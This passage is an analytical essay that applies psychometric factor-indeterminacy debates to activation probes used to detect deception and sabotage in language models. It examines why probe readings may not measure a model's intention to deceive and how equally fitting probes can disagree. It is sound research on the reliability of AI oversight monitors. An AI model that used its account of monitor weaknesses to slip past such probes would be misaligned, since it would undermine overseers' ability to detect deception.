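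Maraun was willing to accept much of this loss. *Myths and confusions* (Maraun, 2003), a book-length manuscript, extended his criticism to latent variable models, the general class that explains data by unobserved variables. In one chapter, he treats unobservability itself as a myth. The practical loss may also be smaller than McDonald suggested, because people who reject factor scores can still use components. For example, a school can still add up a pupil's marks and test how well the total predicts later results.

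### Does a posterior solve the problem?

Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should quantify the uncertainty in factor scores, but denies that this removes the indeterminacy. One of his objections is that the most plausible values, taken together, vary too little to form a solution. If a school recorded ĝ for every pupil, each score would be the best guess for that pupil, but the full set of scores could not be g for the group.

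A defender of Bartholomew can answer that each ĝ summarizes one pupil's posterior, and that such summaries should vary less than the values they predict. Temperature forecasts for a month ahead also vary less than the temperatures themselves, even though each day has a definite temperature. The full posterior does contain solutions, because for a large group, drawing one value at random from each pupil's posterior is the same construction that produced Set A.

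Peeters also objects that the spread of the posterior allows infinitely many alternative ways of scoring people. In his example, where ρ² is 0.5, moving all the predictions to the top of the 95% range gives almost everyone a score above the average, and moving them to the bottom gives almost everyone a score below it. But the posterior treats each pupil's deviation from the prediction as independent, so a thousand pupils are very unlikely to all deviate that far in the same direction. The shifted scores would also violate the model's requirement of a mean of 0. Peeters's main point doesn't depend on this example, though, since Sets A and B have the correct mean and still score Ben differently.

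Peeters is therefore right that a posterior describes the indeterminacy without removing it. This is a problem for Bartholomew only if he promised more than a description, and Peeters reports him as claiming that a proper account of the uncertainty would resolve the issue. A more modest defender can say that a pupil's g, like any other unknown quantity, stays uncertain until someone collects better evidence. But this assumes that Ben has one g, which Maraun denies. The calculation cannot help settle that question, because it gives the same 19% whether or not the assumption is true.

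### Realism about a common cause

Whether Ben has one g depends on whether some real attribute of pupils produces the correlations between their marks. Steiger illustrates a common cause with house fires. Larger fires bring out more fire trucks and also do more damage, so the two are correlated. Each fire has one size, and a set of random numbers that accounted for the correlation just as well would not be a second, equally correct size. People know the single-value view is right about fires from looking at fires, not from factor analysis, and nobody can look at g in the same way.

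Johnson nevertheless sees a reason to take unobserved causes seriously. He connects the factor model with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two things should come from some causal structure that affects both. In the school example, the marks are correlated, but they would not be among pupils with the same g. A component cannot explain the correlation in this way, so Johnson concludes that a linear model generally cannot both satisfy Reichenbach's principle and have determinate scores.

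This gives Johnson an answer to an argument by the philosopher John Norton. When two theories make the same predictions and differ only in some extra structure, Norton thinks the structure usually represents nothing real. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, the ether was at rest in one particular frame of reference, but no observation could show which. The random part of a factor score, s, seems superfluous in the same way. Johnson replies that dropping s would also mean giving up the claim that a common cause fully accounts for the correlations, and that claim may be true. So s is not a fiction merely because we can't work it out from the marks. This is a good reply to Norton, but it helps only someone who already has grounds to believe in the common cause.

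Johnson is also less confident than Bartholomew about how much can be known. The 19% chance for Ben depends on the normal distribution, but the requirements on means, variances and correlations allow s to have almost any shape. Johnson compares a symmetric version with a heavily skewed one that fits the same data. In the skewed version, a small group of people have exceptionally high ability, but there is no similar group with exceptionally low ability. The shape could differ between two schools with identical marks and loadings.

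Johnson doubts that a Bayesian statistician could solve this by putting a prior on the possible shapes as well, because the prior would have to cover nearly every probability distribution and he sees no principled way to weight them. He suggests Chebyshev's inequality instead, which guarantees that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the marks carry no information about s, Ben's range widens to between −1.49 and 2.67. A one-sided version of the inequality puts the chance that his g is at least 1 between 0 and 56%.

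A school that follows Johnson would have little basis for deciding whether Ben meets its standard. It could use the 19% figure only if it had independent reasons to believe that g is roughly normal among pupils with marks like his. Johnson accepts that his approach would make it harder to get convincing results from factor analysis. But he rejects what he calls Maraun's hopelessness, and thinks researchers should study the indeterminacy in theories that matter to them.

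### Indeterminacy as measurement uncertainty

In *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty*, Rigdon and colleagues (2019) argue that factor indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty in the sense used in metrology, the science of measurement. Physical scientists report this uncertainty with their measurements, and it covers more than random error. Rigdon and colleagues want psychologists to quantify factor indeterminacy and improve their measurements to reduce it.

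They consider it a fundamental threat to validity because it blurs the link between a common factor and the concept it represents. For example, if musical talent is uncorrelated with all four school tests, using it as s produces a solution that correlates with musical talent at 0.46, and reversing its sign produces one that correlates at −0.46. The four tests therefore can't show whether musical pupils tend to have more g, less g or neither, even in an unlimited sample.

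The advice to the school would be to record Ben's 0.59 with its uncertainty, and to improve the tests before using them to enforce such a precise standard. Someone on Maraun's side can accept this advice but question the reason for it. Describing indeterminacy as uncertainty about Ben's g assumes that he has one, just as a laboratory's uncertainty about an object's mass assumes that the object has a mass.

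### Where the decisions differ

If the course has a fixed number of places, the dispute does not affect who gets them. The school can rank pupils by ĝ, which puts Anna, at 0.71, ahead of Ben. Ranking them by their chance of having a g of at least 1 (26% for Anna and 19% for Ben) gives the same order, because under the normal model this chance rises with ĝ. Neither camp would have the school admit Ben because of his score in Set A or reject him because of his score in Set B.

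The positions differ in practice when the school applies a fixed standard or considers further testing. On Bartholomew's view, the school can say that Ben probably falls short of the required g. A fifth test could then provide more evidence about the same quantity, and would be worth giving if the result might change the decision. Steiger expects that new tests will almost never fit the existing factor, and that adding them produces a different one. On his view, a fifth test would give the school a new weighted sum of marks, and the school would have to check again how well that sum predicts success on the course. In the meantime, it could tell Ben that his weighted marks were below its cut-off, but not that he probably lacked the g for the course.

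## Whether a probe reading is a factor score

A probe reading is the same kind of number as Ben's weighted marks. The school can calculate those whatever it believes about g, and anyone who uses the same weights will also get 0.59. Likewise, the activations and the probe's weights completely determine the reading. Indeterminacy becomes a problem when a developer treats the reading as a measurement of something further, such as an intention to deceive.

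### Readings as components

The analyst who built Sets A and B could add random numbers to ĝ and still satisfy the factor model, but adding random numbers to a probe reading makes it wrong.

This is also true of more elaborate probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, describes the most studied kind as a logistic regression on one layer and one token, and compares it with larger designs. One of these combines activations from several layers and many tokens, using their covariances as well as their averages. Its readings aren't simple weighted sums, but they are still calculated only from activations.

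In psychometric terms, the reading of a linear probe is a component (the added constant makes no difference). Schönemann and Steiger (1976) proposed a general theory of components, which they considered simpler and more logical than factor analysis. With a single component, their regression component model works like this:

1. The analyst chooses a weight for each test. If b is the list of weights, each pupil's component is t = bᵀx.
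2. The analyst regresses each test on t. The slopes are the loadings, f = Σb/(bᵀΣb).
3. The residuals are whatever t fails to predict, e = x − ft.

Once the analyst has chosen b, the marks determine everything else. Factor analysis instead starts with the loadings, and no formula then gives the scores.

The drawback is that the component no longer explains why the tests are correlated. Vocabulary and arithmetic marks are uncorrelated among pupils with the same g, but among pupils with the same ĝ they correlate at −0.59. If two pupils have the same weighted total, the one with the better vocabulary mark must have done worse on something else. As Steiger notes, the residuals of a component model can't all be uncorrelated.

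Schönemann and Steiger showed that a component model can be defined that data can refute and that no data can distinguish from the factor model. It is therefore misleading to defend factor analysis, as its supporters sometimes do, by saying that data can refute a factor model whereas anyone can calculate a component from any data. For the school tests, such a component model could require the residuals to be correlated in exactly the pattern that ĝ leaves when one factor fits. Marks would meet this requirement if and only if they fit the factor model, so a good fit to the factor model is not evidence that anything exists beyond the component.

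Steiger would name a component by its weights, and compares them to the recipe for a dish. This works for school tests because people know what a vocabulary test is. A probe's weights are also a complete recipe, but they combine thousands of activations that mean little individually, so developers have to name the probe after its training labels instead. For example, the weights of the mass-mean probe, one of several designs in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), are the average activation of the deceptive examples minus the average activation of the honest ones. If a developer sorted the same examples by topic, the same formula would produce a topic probe.

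### From the reading to an intention

Some uses of a probe need only the component. A company that wants to predict which conversations its reviewers will call deceptive can compare the readings with the reviewers' decisions. But the name "deception probe" suggests that the reading reflects a state of the language model, and a claim about that state needs more support than a claim about the reading.

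Business research has a similar gap. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines a score that researchers calculate by counting words and then compare across firms, sectors and years. It tests whether the index's six parts behave like effects of one underlying attribute. According to the study, conclusions about that attribute don't automatically apply to the published score. With probes, the main risk is the reverse, that people will treat confidence in the reading as confidence in the intention.

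Whether there is an intention behind the probe reading depends partly on the direction of causation between the intention and the observed variables. Psychologists call a measurement model reflective if the attribute causes the observed variables, and formative if the observed variables produce or make up the attribute. According to *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, a reflective attribute exists independently of the measures, while a formative one exists because of the combination of its indicators. The common factor model is reflective, since ability is supposed to cause the marks. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* reports that intelligence researchers have rarely adopted formative models, although these have existed since at least the 1960s, and attributes this partly to habit.

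Not all formative models remove indeterminacy. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* separates composites from models with causal indicators. A composite is a component, so its scores are determinate. In a model with causal indicators, the observed variables contribute to the attribute, but unmeasured influences may too, in which case the scores remain indeterminate.

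For example, *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* argues that researchers who analysed questionnaires of this type had often got the direction of causation wrong. Attentive nursing contributes to a family's satisfaction, not the other way round. Researchers who correct the direction can't estimate the model unless they also have at least two variables that satisfaction itself affects.

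An intention to deceive could fit either description. If it is a pattern in the activations, the activations make it up and the measurement model is formative. Peeters uses "formative" for hidden variables that a network computes forward from its input, and a language model computes all its activations that way. But a pattern at one layer also affects the activations at later layers, much as ability affects marks, so a probe at a later layer could be reading the pattern's effects. The probe reading is formative in both cases, because the developer calculates it from activations.

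A developer who takes the formative view still needs something like the satisfaction study's two extra variables, because calling a pattern of activations an intention to deceive implies that it has certain effects, perhaps false statements and attempts to conceal them. Without evidence of such effects, the name gives no information beyond the weighted sum.

### What labels add

The developer of a probe has labels, which Spearman lacked. The psychologist Beauducel points out that factor score estimates aren't estimates in the usual sense, because there are no true values for them to approximate. A probe has its labels to approximate. If the labels record exactly what the developer wants to know, the problem of indeterminacy disappears.

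The labels used to train these probes rarely record an intention. *AgentDecept* carefully describes its probe as detecting a signal "associated with judged falsification". In the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, the label records whether the instruction asked for dishonesty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on this kind of label did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers when a model gave its own responses in a game. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some developers had called their probes deception probes although they had effectively trained lie detectors. Deception is different from lying because a person can deceive someone with true statements.

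A label is therefore usually an outside criterion somehow related to the intention. Psychometricians have worked out how much we can learn about a factor from such a criterion.

### The limits of an outside criterion

Suppose a teacher rates the ability of every pupil, and call the standardized rating c. The school can calculate how c correlates with each test, and therefore its covariance with ĝ, but it wants the correlation between c and g. Steiger (1979), in *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors*, proved a theorem that gives the range of possible values for that correlation.

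The range follows from the construction of rival scores. Since g is ĝ + √(1 − ρ²) · s, its correlation with c is

cov(ĝ, c) + √(1 − ρ²) · cov(s, c).

The school knows the first term but not the second. Because s is uncorrelated with all the tests, it can covary only with the part of c that the tests don't predict. If R² is the share of c's variance that they do predict, the rest of c has variance 1 − R², and its covariance with s can be anything from −√(1 − R²) to √(1 − R²). For any factor ξ, the correlation with c can therefore lie anywhere within

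cov(ξ̂, c) ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − R²)).

If the covariance is 0.5, ρ² is 0.8 and R² is 0.5, the correlation between the teacher's ratings and g could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82 (0.5 ± 0.32). The ratings could be an excellent guide to g or a very poor one, and rating more pupils wouldn't narrow the range. The correlation between the ratings and the component ĝ has a single value, 0.56, which the school can calculate directly.

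The range shrinks to a point if the tests predict c perfectly, but then c can be computed from the test scores and adds no information about the pupils. If a criterion does add information, the tests and the criterion together only narrow its correlation with g to a range. The school would have to learn the exact correlation from some other source. If it learned that the correlation was 0.82, the top of the range, only one set of scores would remain possible.

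Haagen and Schönemann (1987), in *On the Use of Factor Scores for Prediction*, used a numerical example to show that this freedom lets intelligence factors perfectly predict any criterion, including the dates of Easter Sunday. The construction of rival scores suggests how this is possible. We could assign each pupil the date of Easter in a different year, remove whatever the tests predict, and use the standardized remainder as s. The resulting g satisfies the factor model, and anyone who knows a pupil's marks and g can work out the date exactly, but the prediction is worthless because we used the dates to construct g.

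A developer can't apply Steiger's range directly to a probe. The school gets ρ² and ĝ from the loadings, but no comparable model tells the developer how strongly each activation is related to an intention, so even the middle of the range is unknown. The developer can reason through the labels instead. If the reading correlates with the labels at a, and the labels correlate with the intention at b, the same geometry puts the correlation between the reading and the intention within

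ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a at 0.9 and b at 0.8, the probe's correlation with the intention could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. This is much better than having no labels, but still a wide range. If the probe reproduced the labels perfectly, including every labelling mistake, the correlation would be exactly 0.8. A probe that sometimes disagrees with its labels could be more accurate than they are, or much less accurate, and a test against the same labels can't show which. The developer also needs separate evidence about b, because an AUROC measures only how well the readings match the labels.

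### Recorded activations and their effects

Steiger's example of a process that suits the factor model is an EEG, in which several sensors pick up signals from common sources in the brain, mixed with random electrical noise. A language model's activations are different because software can record the numbers the network itself uses, with no sensor noise. Those numbers also go on to produce the output, whereas a pupil's marks are only noisy effects of ability.

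This difference matters a lot if an intention to deceive is a function of the activations. A complete record of the activations would then determine the intention, with no s left over, just as an error-free test of g would determine each pupil's g.

However, a probe may use only a small part of the record. A standard linear probe reads one layer at one token, so an intention spread over many layers and tokens could be perfectly determinate but hard to predict from that one layer and token. The developer might also define the intention more broadly, by how the model would behave across many situations, but the activations from one conversation come from only one of them. Ward makes a similar point about universe scores. Even if researchers define a person's score in advance as the average over all conditions of measurement, they can't determine it uniquely, because they can't observe all those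 conditions.

The activations at a layer jointly affect the output, but this doesn't show that the output depends much on the particular combination that a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined this in Gemma 2 9B, using 1,600 factual statements and a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive instruction-following. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each.

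The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would produce almost no overlap in the top 16 and about 2 in the top 200, so the probe and the answer have something in common. But most of the features closest to the probe were not among those that mattered most for the answer. The ranking by importance to the answer uses gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, so it could miss features that matter only when they change a lot.

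The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is a more extreme case, because it read activations from a different model that had only replayed Gemini's transcripts. These activations had no influence on what Gemini did, yet the probe's AUROC was close to 1. So a probe can detect a behaviour very well without reading any of its causes. In this setup, the activations are effects of the transcript, which makes them more like test marks than the usual description of activation probes suggests.

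### Three separate questions

A probe reading is not a factor score, but people often use it as if it measured an unobserved state. This use raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

- Is there a determinate latent state? This is a question about the language model, and it would remain even if nobody had built a probe. The activations might fix whether the model intends to deceive, or they might leave it open, as four marks leave g open. The number of activations matters here, which is the subject of "Whether thousands of activation dimensions remove the problem".
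- Do the data single out one probe? Probes A and B disagreed about the new conversation, although each reading was perfectly determinate. This could happen even if the intention were real and fully determined by the activations. "Different probes and features that fit the same activations" looks at how much such probes differ in practice.
- Do the labels single out one concept? Suppose only one probe fitted the data. It could still be reading the instruction to be dishonest instead of the intention to deceive, if the two always occurred together in training. More examples of the same kind would not help, for reasons that "When the labels fit more than one concept" explains.

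## Whether thousands of activation dimensions remove the problem

A developer who records one layer of a language model has several thousand numbers for each token, compared with the school's four marks for each pupil. Since adding tests makes a factor more determinate, a factor behind that many activations might have too little indeterminacy to matter. Suppose 4,000 variables each load 0.5 on one factor, with uncorrelated errors. The equal-loading formula gives a ρ² of 4,000/4,003 and a γ of 0.9985. Even the two most different sets of scores would rank fewer than 2% of pairs in opposite orders. The leftover standard deviation would be 0.03, compared with 0.46 for the four school tests, so even a gap as small as the 0.12 between Anna and Ben would be fairly reliable.

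### Peeters's limit theorem

According to Peeters, Piaggio had already shown in the 1930s that the indeterminate part of g vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Peeters's own theorem, from 2026, generalizes a later result of Guttman's to any factor model whose loadings and error variances have unique values. The leftover variances are the diagonal entries of

(Φ⁻¹ + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹.

With one factor and uncorrelated errors, ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ is just S, the sum of each test's squared loading divided by its error variance, and the leftover variance is 1/(1 + S). The proof shows that the corresponding sum for every factor grows without limit as the number of variables grows, so the inverse shrinks to zero. It needs three main conditions:

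- The number of factors stays finite.
- Each factor affects a fixed share of the variables. The share can be small, but it can't dwindle as the number of variables grows.
- The effects don't fade away. Relative to the errors, every nonzero loading stays above some minimum, however small.

When these conditions hold, all the rival sets of scores converge on the best linear prediction, which itself comes to satisfy the model. Bartholomew's posterior for each pupil narrows to a single point. None of this requires normal distributions, and because s disappears, Johnson's worry about its unknown shape no longer applies. Maraun and Bartholomew would give Ben the same score even if they still disagreed about what a factor is.

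The table shows how well 4,000 variables determine one factor in different circumstances. The first two rows meet the conditions, and each of the others violates one of them.

| Loadings | Errors | ρ² | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | Uncorrelated | 0.9993 | 0.9985 |
| All 0.05 | Uncorrelated | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 for 20 variables, zero for the rest | Uncorrelated | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| All 0.5 | Correlated at 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
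| 0.71, 0.45, 0.32, 0.24 and so on, towards zero | Uncorrelated | 0.62 | 0.24 |

A loading of 0.05 would look negligible in a psychological test, but thousands of them add up. In the last row, though, the variables contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on to S, so S stays below 1.65 however many variables there are. Correlated errors also limit how well the variables determine the factor, because the part the errors share doesn't average out. With a correlation of 0.1, 4,000 variables determine the factor only about as well as 10 variables with uncorrelated errors. Peeters allows some correlation, for example within small groups of variables, but an error shared by all the variables violates the condition on fading effects, because each new variable then adds less information than the last.

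### The same conditions in a layer of activations

A layer with 4,000 activations supplies 4,000 indicators of deception only if deception affects them all. If it affects 20 of them, the factor is no more determinate than it would be with 20 tests. Peeters therefore prefers distributed representations, in which many variables carry each factor, and notes that forcing most loadings to zero makes factors less determinate. A deception probe may well have a nonzero weight for every activation, but this doesn't show that deception affects them all, because weights and loadings can differ a lot, as they did for the memory test.

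Deception might also affect the activations only indirectly, perhaps through four intermediate features, such as keeping track of what the user believes. If these features depended on deception just as the school tests depend on g, γ for deception would still be 0.57, even if the activations determined all four features exactly. Peeters makes a similar point about deep generative models, in which each layer of hidden variables produces the layer below. Higher layers have fewer indicators, so their variables are less determinate. A language model computes its activations in the other direction, so this argument doesn't make the activations indeterminate, but it does apply to a hidden cause inferred from a handful of features.

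The condition that errors be uncorrelated is harder to meet. Software records activations without sensor noise, so in a one-factor model of deception, the "error" in an activation is everything else that affects it, including the text's topic, language and tone. These influences probably affect many activations at once, which would make the errors correlate. An analyst can add separate factors for topic, language and tone, but this solves the problem only if they affect the activations in a different pattern from deception.

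Two concepts can both be determinate even if their loadings differ on only a few activations, as long as the remaining errors are independent. Suppose deception and role-play are uncorrelated factors, and both have loadings of 0.5 on all 4,000 activations. The activations then determine the sum of the two factors almost exactly, but γ for each factor separately is 0. Changing the role-play loadings to −0.5 on just 20 activations raises γ to 0.95 for each factor, because those 20 carry information about the difference between the factors.

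Peeters suggests a check that developers could try on recorded activations. If a factor model with many indicators is right, the inverse of the covariance matrix should be close to diagonal. When there are more variables than cases, the check uses a generalized inverse instead. A result far from diagonal would count against the model, though a nearly diagonal one would not prove it right.

The number of factors may be a bigger obstacle than their overlap. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, describe the widely discussed superposition hypothesis, according to which language models represent more features than they have neurons, with different features overlapping in the same neurons. For uncorrelated factors, the values of ρ² add up to

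p − trace(ΨΣ⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This total can't exceed p, the number of variables. If 4,000 activations represent 8,000 uncorrelated features, the average ρ² is at most 0.5 and the average γ is at most 0, even with no noise at all.

That limit applies to weighted sums. Other methods can do better if few features are active at once. For example, three features can share two dimensions if only one is active at a time, because the direction of the activation shows which one it is. Such a method relies on the assumption that features are rarely active, not on the number of dimensions.

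### A pool of items for deception

The limit theorem describes what happens as the number of variables grows, but a developer can't add activations to a layer. A wider network would be a different model with its own activations. To talk about a factor with infinitely many indicators, we need to say which further indicators would count.

Spearman appealed to an infinite domain of tests in his 1929 answer to Wilson. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, develops the idea for questionnaires and exams. On his account, an attribute such as anxiety is what an infinite pool of items has in common. A person's score on the whole pool defines their anxiety, and a real questionnaire estimates it from a finite number of items. The factor is then the limit of a series of observations that nobody could finish but that is possible in principle, so it is not hidden. Without such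 a pool, McDonald argues, adding or dropping a single item would change what the test measures, which is close to what Steiger believes.

McDonald suggests testing whether a pool exists by asking whether a researcher who has some items can write another of the same kind. Someone with a few items about feeling tense can easily write one about coping with problems, but a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies has to stop at nine items. Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough to treat the pool as infinite. With loadings of 0.5, 15 variables give a γ of only 0.67, although Guttman conjectured that 10 to 15 would closely approximate an infinite domain. McDonald wants researchers to ask whether a large pool exists for their attribute, and to accept that it may not.

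Steiger had already objected in 1994 that supporters of infinite domains never explained how to define one without circularity. They assume that the factors behind the current tests are also behind infinitely many tests that nobody has written. A pool that admits only tests that fit the factor will determine the factor, but this doesn't show that tests in the real world would do the same. Mulaik, another defender of the factor model, proposed adding new variables in a series of studies to check whether the earlier factors survived. Steiger replied that each study determines the factor only as far as its own variables allow, so the usual formula for indeterminacy still applies to the largest study so far. If the factors fail to reappear, the researcher can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain.

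McDonald's account avoids part of this charge because it has the researcher choose items by their meaning before seeing any data. But items of the same kind need not share a single factor. McDonald thinks most people would readily treat the pools of vocabulary and arithmetic items as practically infinite, yet he expects analysis to show that both have several dimensions. If the researcher then drops the items that don't fit, Steiger's charge of circularity applies again.

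The same items can also belong to more than one pool. In McDonald's example, one researcher extends an anxiety test with items about feeling anxious when alone, and another extends it with items about feeling anxious in a crowd. The total score on either extension might fit a single factor with the original items, but extraversion would make the two totals differ. McDonald shows that the correlation between two infinitely long extensions could in principle be as low as γ for the original items. He could not see how to construct such an extreme case deliberately, and he notes that analyzing the individual items would reveal the second factor.

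Activations fail McDonald's test because nobody knows what would make another neuron "of the same kind" as those that respond to deception. Scenarios pass, since a researcher can always think of another situation, besides insider trading and sandbagging, in which a model might deceive someone. But a model's average score over many scenarios measures how prone it is to deceive in general, while a monitor has to score a single conversation.

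For a single conversation, the pool could be different ways to continue from the same point. A developer can return the model to that point as often as necessary and ask it to repeat a claim, explain its reasons or correct anything misleading. This pool is practically unlimited, and what the answers have in common would be fairly close to what people mean by an intention to deceive. It could still split as the anxiety pool does if one researcher added questions that tempt the model to lie outright and another added questions that it can answer with misleading truths. The activations at the original point are not a sample from either pool, so having 4,000 of them doesn't help determine which pool a probe's reading estimates.

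### What next-token prediction recovers

Another argument for determinacy is based on how language models learn. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model that fits enough data must recover the variables that produced the data, though some properties, such as the variables' order or scale, may remain undetermined.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, suppose that hidden concepts, such as topic and sentiment, produce both a stretch of text and the token that follows it. Each concept has a finite number of values, and the concepts can depend on one another in any way. Training has worked perfectly, so the language model predicts the next token with the true probabilities. Let x be the text, f(x) the model's final-layer activations, and c₁, c₂ and so on all the possible combinations of concept values. Then

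f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

The brackets contain the log probability of each combination given the text, A is a fixed table of weights, and b is a constant. Under these assumptions, the activations are approximately weighted sums of these log probabilities, which would help to explain why linear probes often work so well.

The approximation depends on three further conditions, which Liu and colleagues consider mild. The model's output weights for different tokens must be varied enough, which is almost certain in practice. The text and the next token together must nearly determine the values of all the concepts. Switching from one token to another must not change the probabilities of the concepts too much.

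The matrix A remains free, which leaves more freedom than the usual phrase "up to a linear transformation" suggests. A has a column for every combination of concept values. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Even 4,096 columns can't all be linearly independent in 4,000 dimensions, so different sets of probabilities can produce the same activations, and nobody can recover the probabilities from the activations without more assumptions.

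Liu and colleagues could not test the theorem directly on real text, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind it. In simulations with a fixed number of concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, roughly as Peeters's theorem implies. For real language models, they used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in a single yes-or-no concept. A classifier for one concept lined up closely with that concept's direction in the activations, and much less with the directions of the others.

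The requirement that the text and next token nearly determine the concepts is a problem for detecting deception. Liu and colleagues give a speaker's intent as an example of something that can shape a sentence without being visible in it. Their model permits such concepts, but the formula becomes less accurate as the text determines them less fully. Even an accurate formula would recover only the probability of the intent. If the text makes honest and deceptive intent equally likely, a probe could recover the 50% probability exactly without reducing the uncertainty about the intent.

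The speaker in this theorem is whoever produced the text, usually a person in the training data. Representing what these speakers intend can help a language model predict their text, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the model's own intentions are among the variables recovered.

### Two attempts to reduce the freedom

Concept Component Analysis, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, is designed to undo the mixing. It relies on a stricter condition, that the text alone nearly determines every concept. Under this condition, the activations are a mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts instead of all their combinations, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need 40 columns instead of about a million. Many ways of undoing the mixture still fit the same activations, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions, so the method also assumes that only a few concepts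 are active in any one text. It trains a network to rebuild the activations from a list of features, with a penalty when many features are active at once.

The 2026 study used the same 27 pairs to compare these features with the outputs of classifiers trained on labels. The average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. But two features that each correlate at 0.70 with the same target can still be uncorrelated with each other, by the same geometry that gives γ. According to the study, several solutions with few active concepts may fit equally well, and some may capture noise.

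The stricter condition makes the method awkward for monitoring deception because it excludes the cases where a probe is most needed, those in which the text doesn't reveal the intention to deceive.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, get a stronger result from more varied data. They define a concept as a direction in some representation of the data, so a case's value on the concept is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. To recover n concepts, a developer typically needs n + 2 datasets. One is a general collection, and each of the others favours particular values of some concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. For any two concepts, some dataset must select for one without selecting for the other. The theorem also assumes that different representations never produce the same data and that the selection has normally distributed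 noise.

Under these assumptions, any two models that fit all the datasets assign each case the same value for each chosen concept, except that the concepts may be in a different order and each may have a different scale and zero point. Identifying five concepts takes 7 datasets even if the representation has 1,000 dimensions, whereas most earlier theorems would have required about 1,000 datasets. The theorem does not cover concepts outside the chosen set.

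This would be enough for a monitor. The developer can choose a threshold to suit any scale and zero point, and a labelled case can show which end of the scale is deceptive. But the developer would need datasets that select for the intention itself, rather than for an instruction to be dishonest or a reviewer's opinion. The developer would also have to know that the intention corresponds to a direction in the representation.

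Rajendran and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic data, where the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. In their experiment with the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, they assumed that truthfulness was a direction because earlier work supported this. Adjusting the model's activations raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, from 25.7% to 29.5%. This suggests that the assumption is useful, but the experiment did not test whether the model had a single, recoverable truthfulness variable.

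### A determinate factor still needs a name

Even if all of Peeters's conditions held for some layer, and the activations determined a factor so well that every rival set of scores agreed, the developer would still have to find out what the factor was. Peeters warns against the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming a factor explains it or shows that it exists. He is willing to treat a factor as real if the factor model describes the data well and the scores are useful, whether or not anyone can put the factor into words.

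That is a reasonable attitude to remote sensing, one of his examples, because a factor behind satellite measurements can be useful without a name. But people act on a deception monitor's readings because the factor is called "deception". The factor could instead be the language model's estimate of how dishonest a text's speaker is, whoever is speaking. Thousands of activations might determine this estimate almost perfectly, yet it would still be high when the model was honestly summarizing a swindler's letters.

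## Different probes and features that fit the same activations

Even if a language model's activations settle whether it intends to deceive, and some linear probe could detect this almost perfectly, a developer still has to find that probe from a limited set of labelled examples. Many probes may fit those examples equally well, and machine-learning researchers call the result predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which is about medical diagnosis, distinguishes this from inaccuracy. A prediction that matches the patient's true condition is still arbitrary if an equally valid model would have predicted something else.

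### Weights that the training examples leave free

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe with weights w on 200 examples from a layer with 2,048 activations. Changing the weights to w + d changes the probe's score on an example with activations h by d·h, so the training scores all stay the same if d·h = 0 for every example. This gives 200 linear equations in the 2,048 components of d, so at least 1,848 linearly independent changes to the weights leave every training score unchanged.

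Probes that give the same readings on the training examples can disagree about a new conversation. For example, with three activations, a deceptive training example might be at (1, 0, 0) and an honest one at (−1, 0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0, c) gives them readings of 1 and −1 for every value of c. But it gives a new conversation at (0.5, 0, −1) a reading of 0.5 − c, which is 0.5 if c is 0 and −0.5 if c is 1, so the conversation looks deceptive to the first probe and honest to the second. The training examples don't determine c because the third activation is 0 in both of them.

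In practice developers rarely notice this choice, because the usual penalty on large weights makes it for them. All values of c fit equally well, so the penalty selects the smallest, c = 0. A penalized logistic regression also has only one best solution, so training it again on the same examples gives the same probe. This isn't true of all classifiers. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models trained on the same data can disagree on typical cases if training involves randomness and the class of models isn't convex. (A class is convex if averaging any two of its members gives another member, as it does for linear probes but not for most neural networks.)

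Still, c = 0 is a convention, and using it amounts to assuming that whatever stayed constant in training has nothing to do with deception. The probe that results from the penalty can also depend on the activations' units. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together in training, with examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The penalty splits the weight evenly, and if we scale the probe to give readings of 1 and −1 in training, a new case at (1, −0.5) gets 0.25. If the developer first multiplies the second activation by 10, which adds no information, the penalty puts about 99% of the weight on that activation (in the original units), and the same case gets −0.49. Standardizing activations before training, a common step, rescales them in this way.

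More data can determine c, whereas testing more pupils never determines a pupil's g. One labelled example with a nonzero third activation would be enough, but any number of examples with a third activation of 0 would leave c as free as before. That freedom is harmless if the third activation is 0 in every conversation the monitor is used on, because all the probes then give the same readings.

### The angle between two probes

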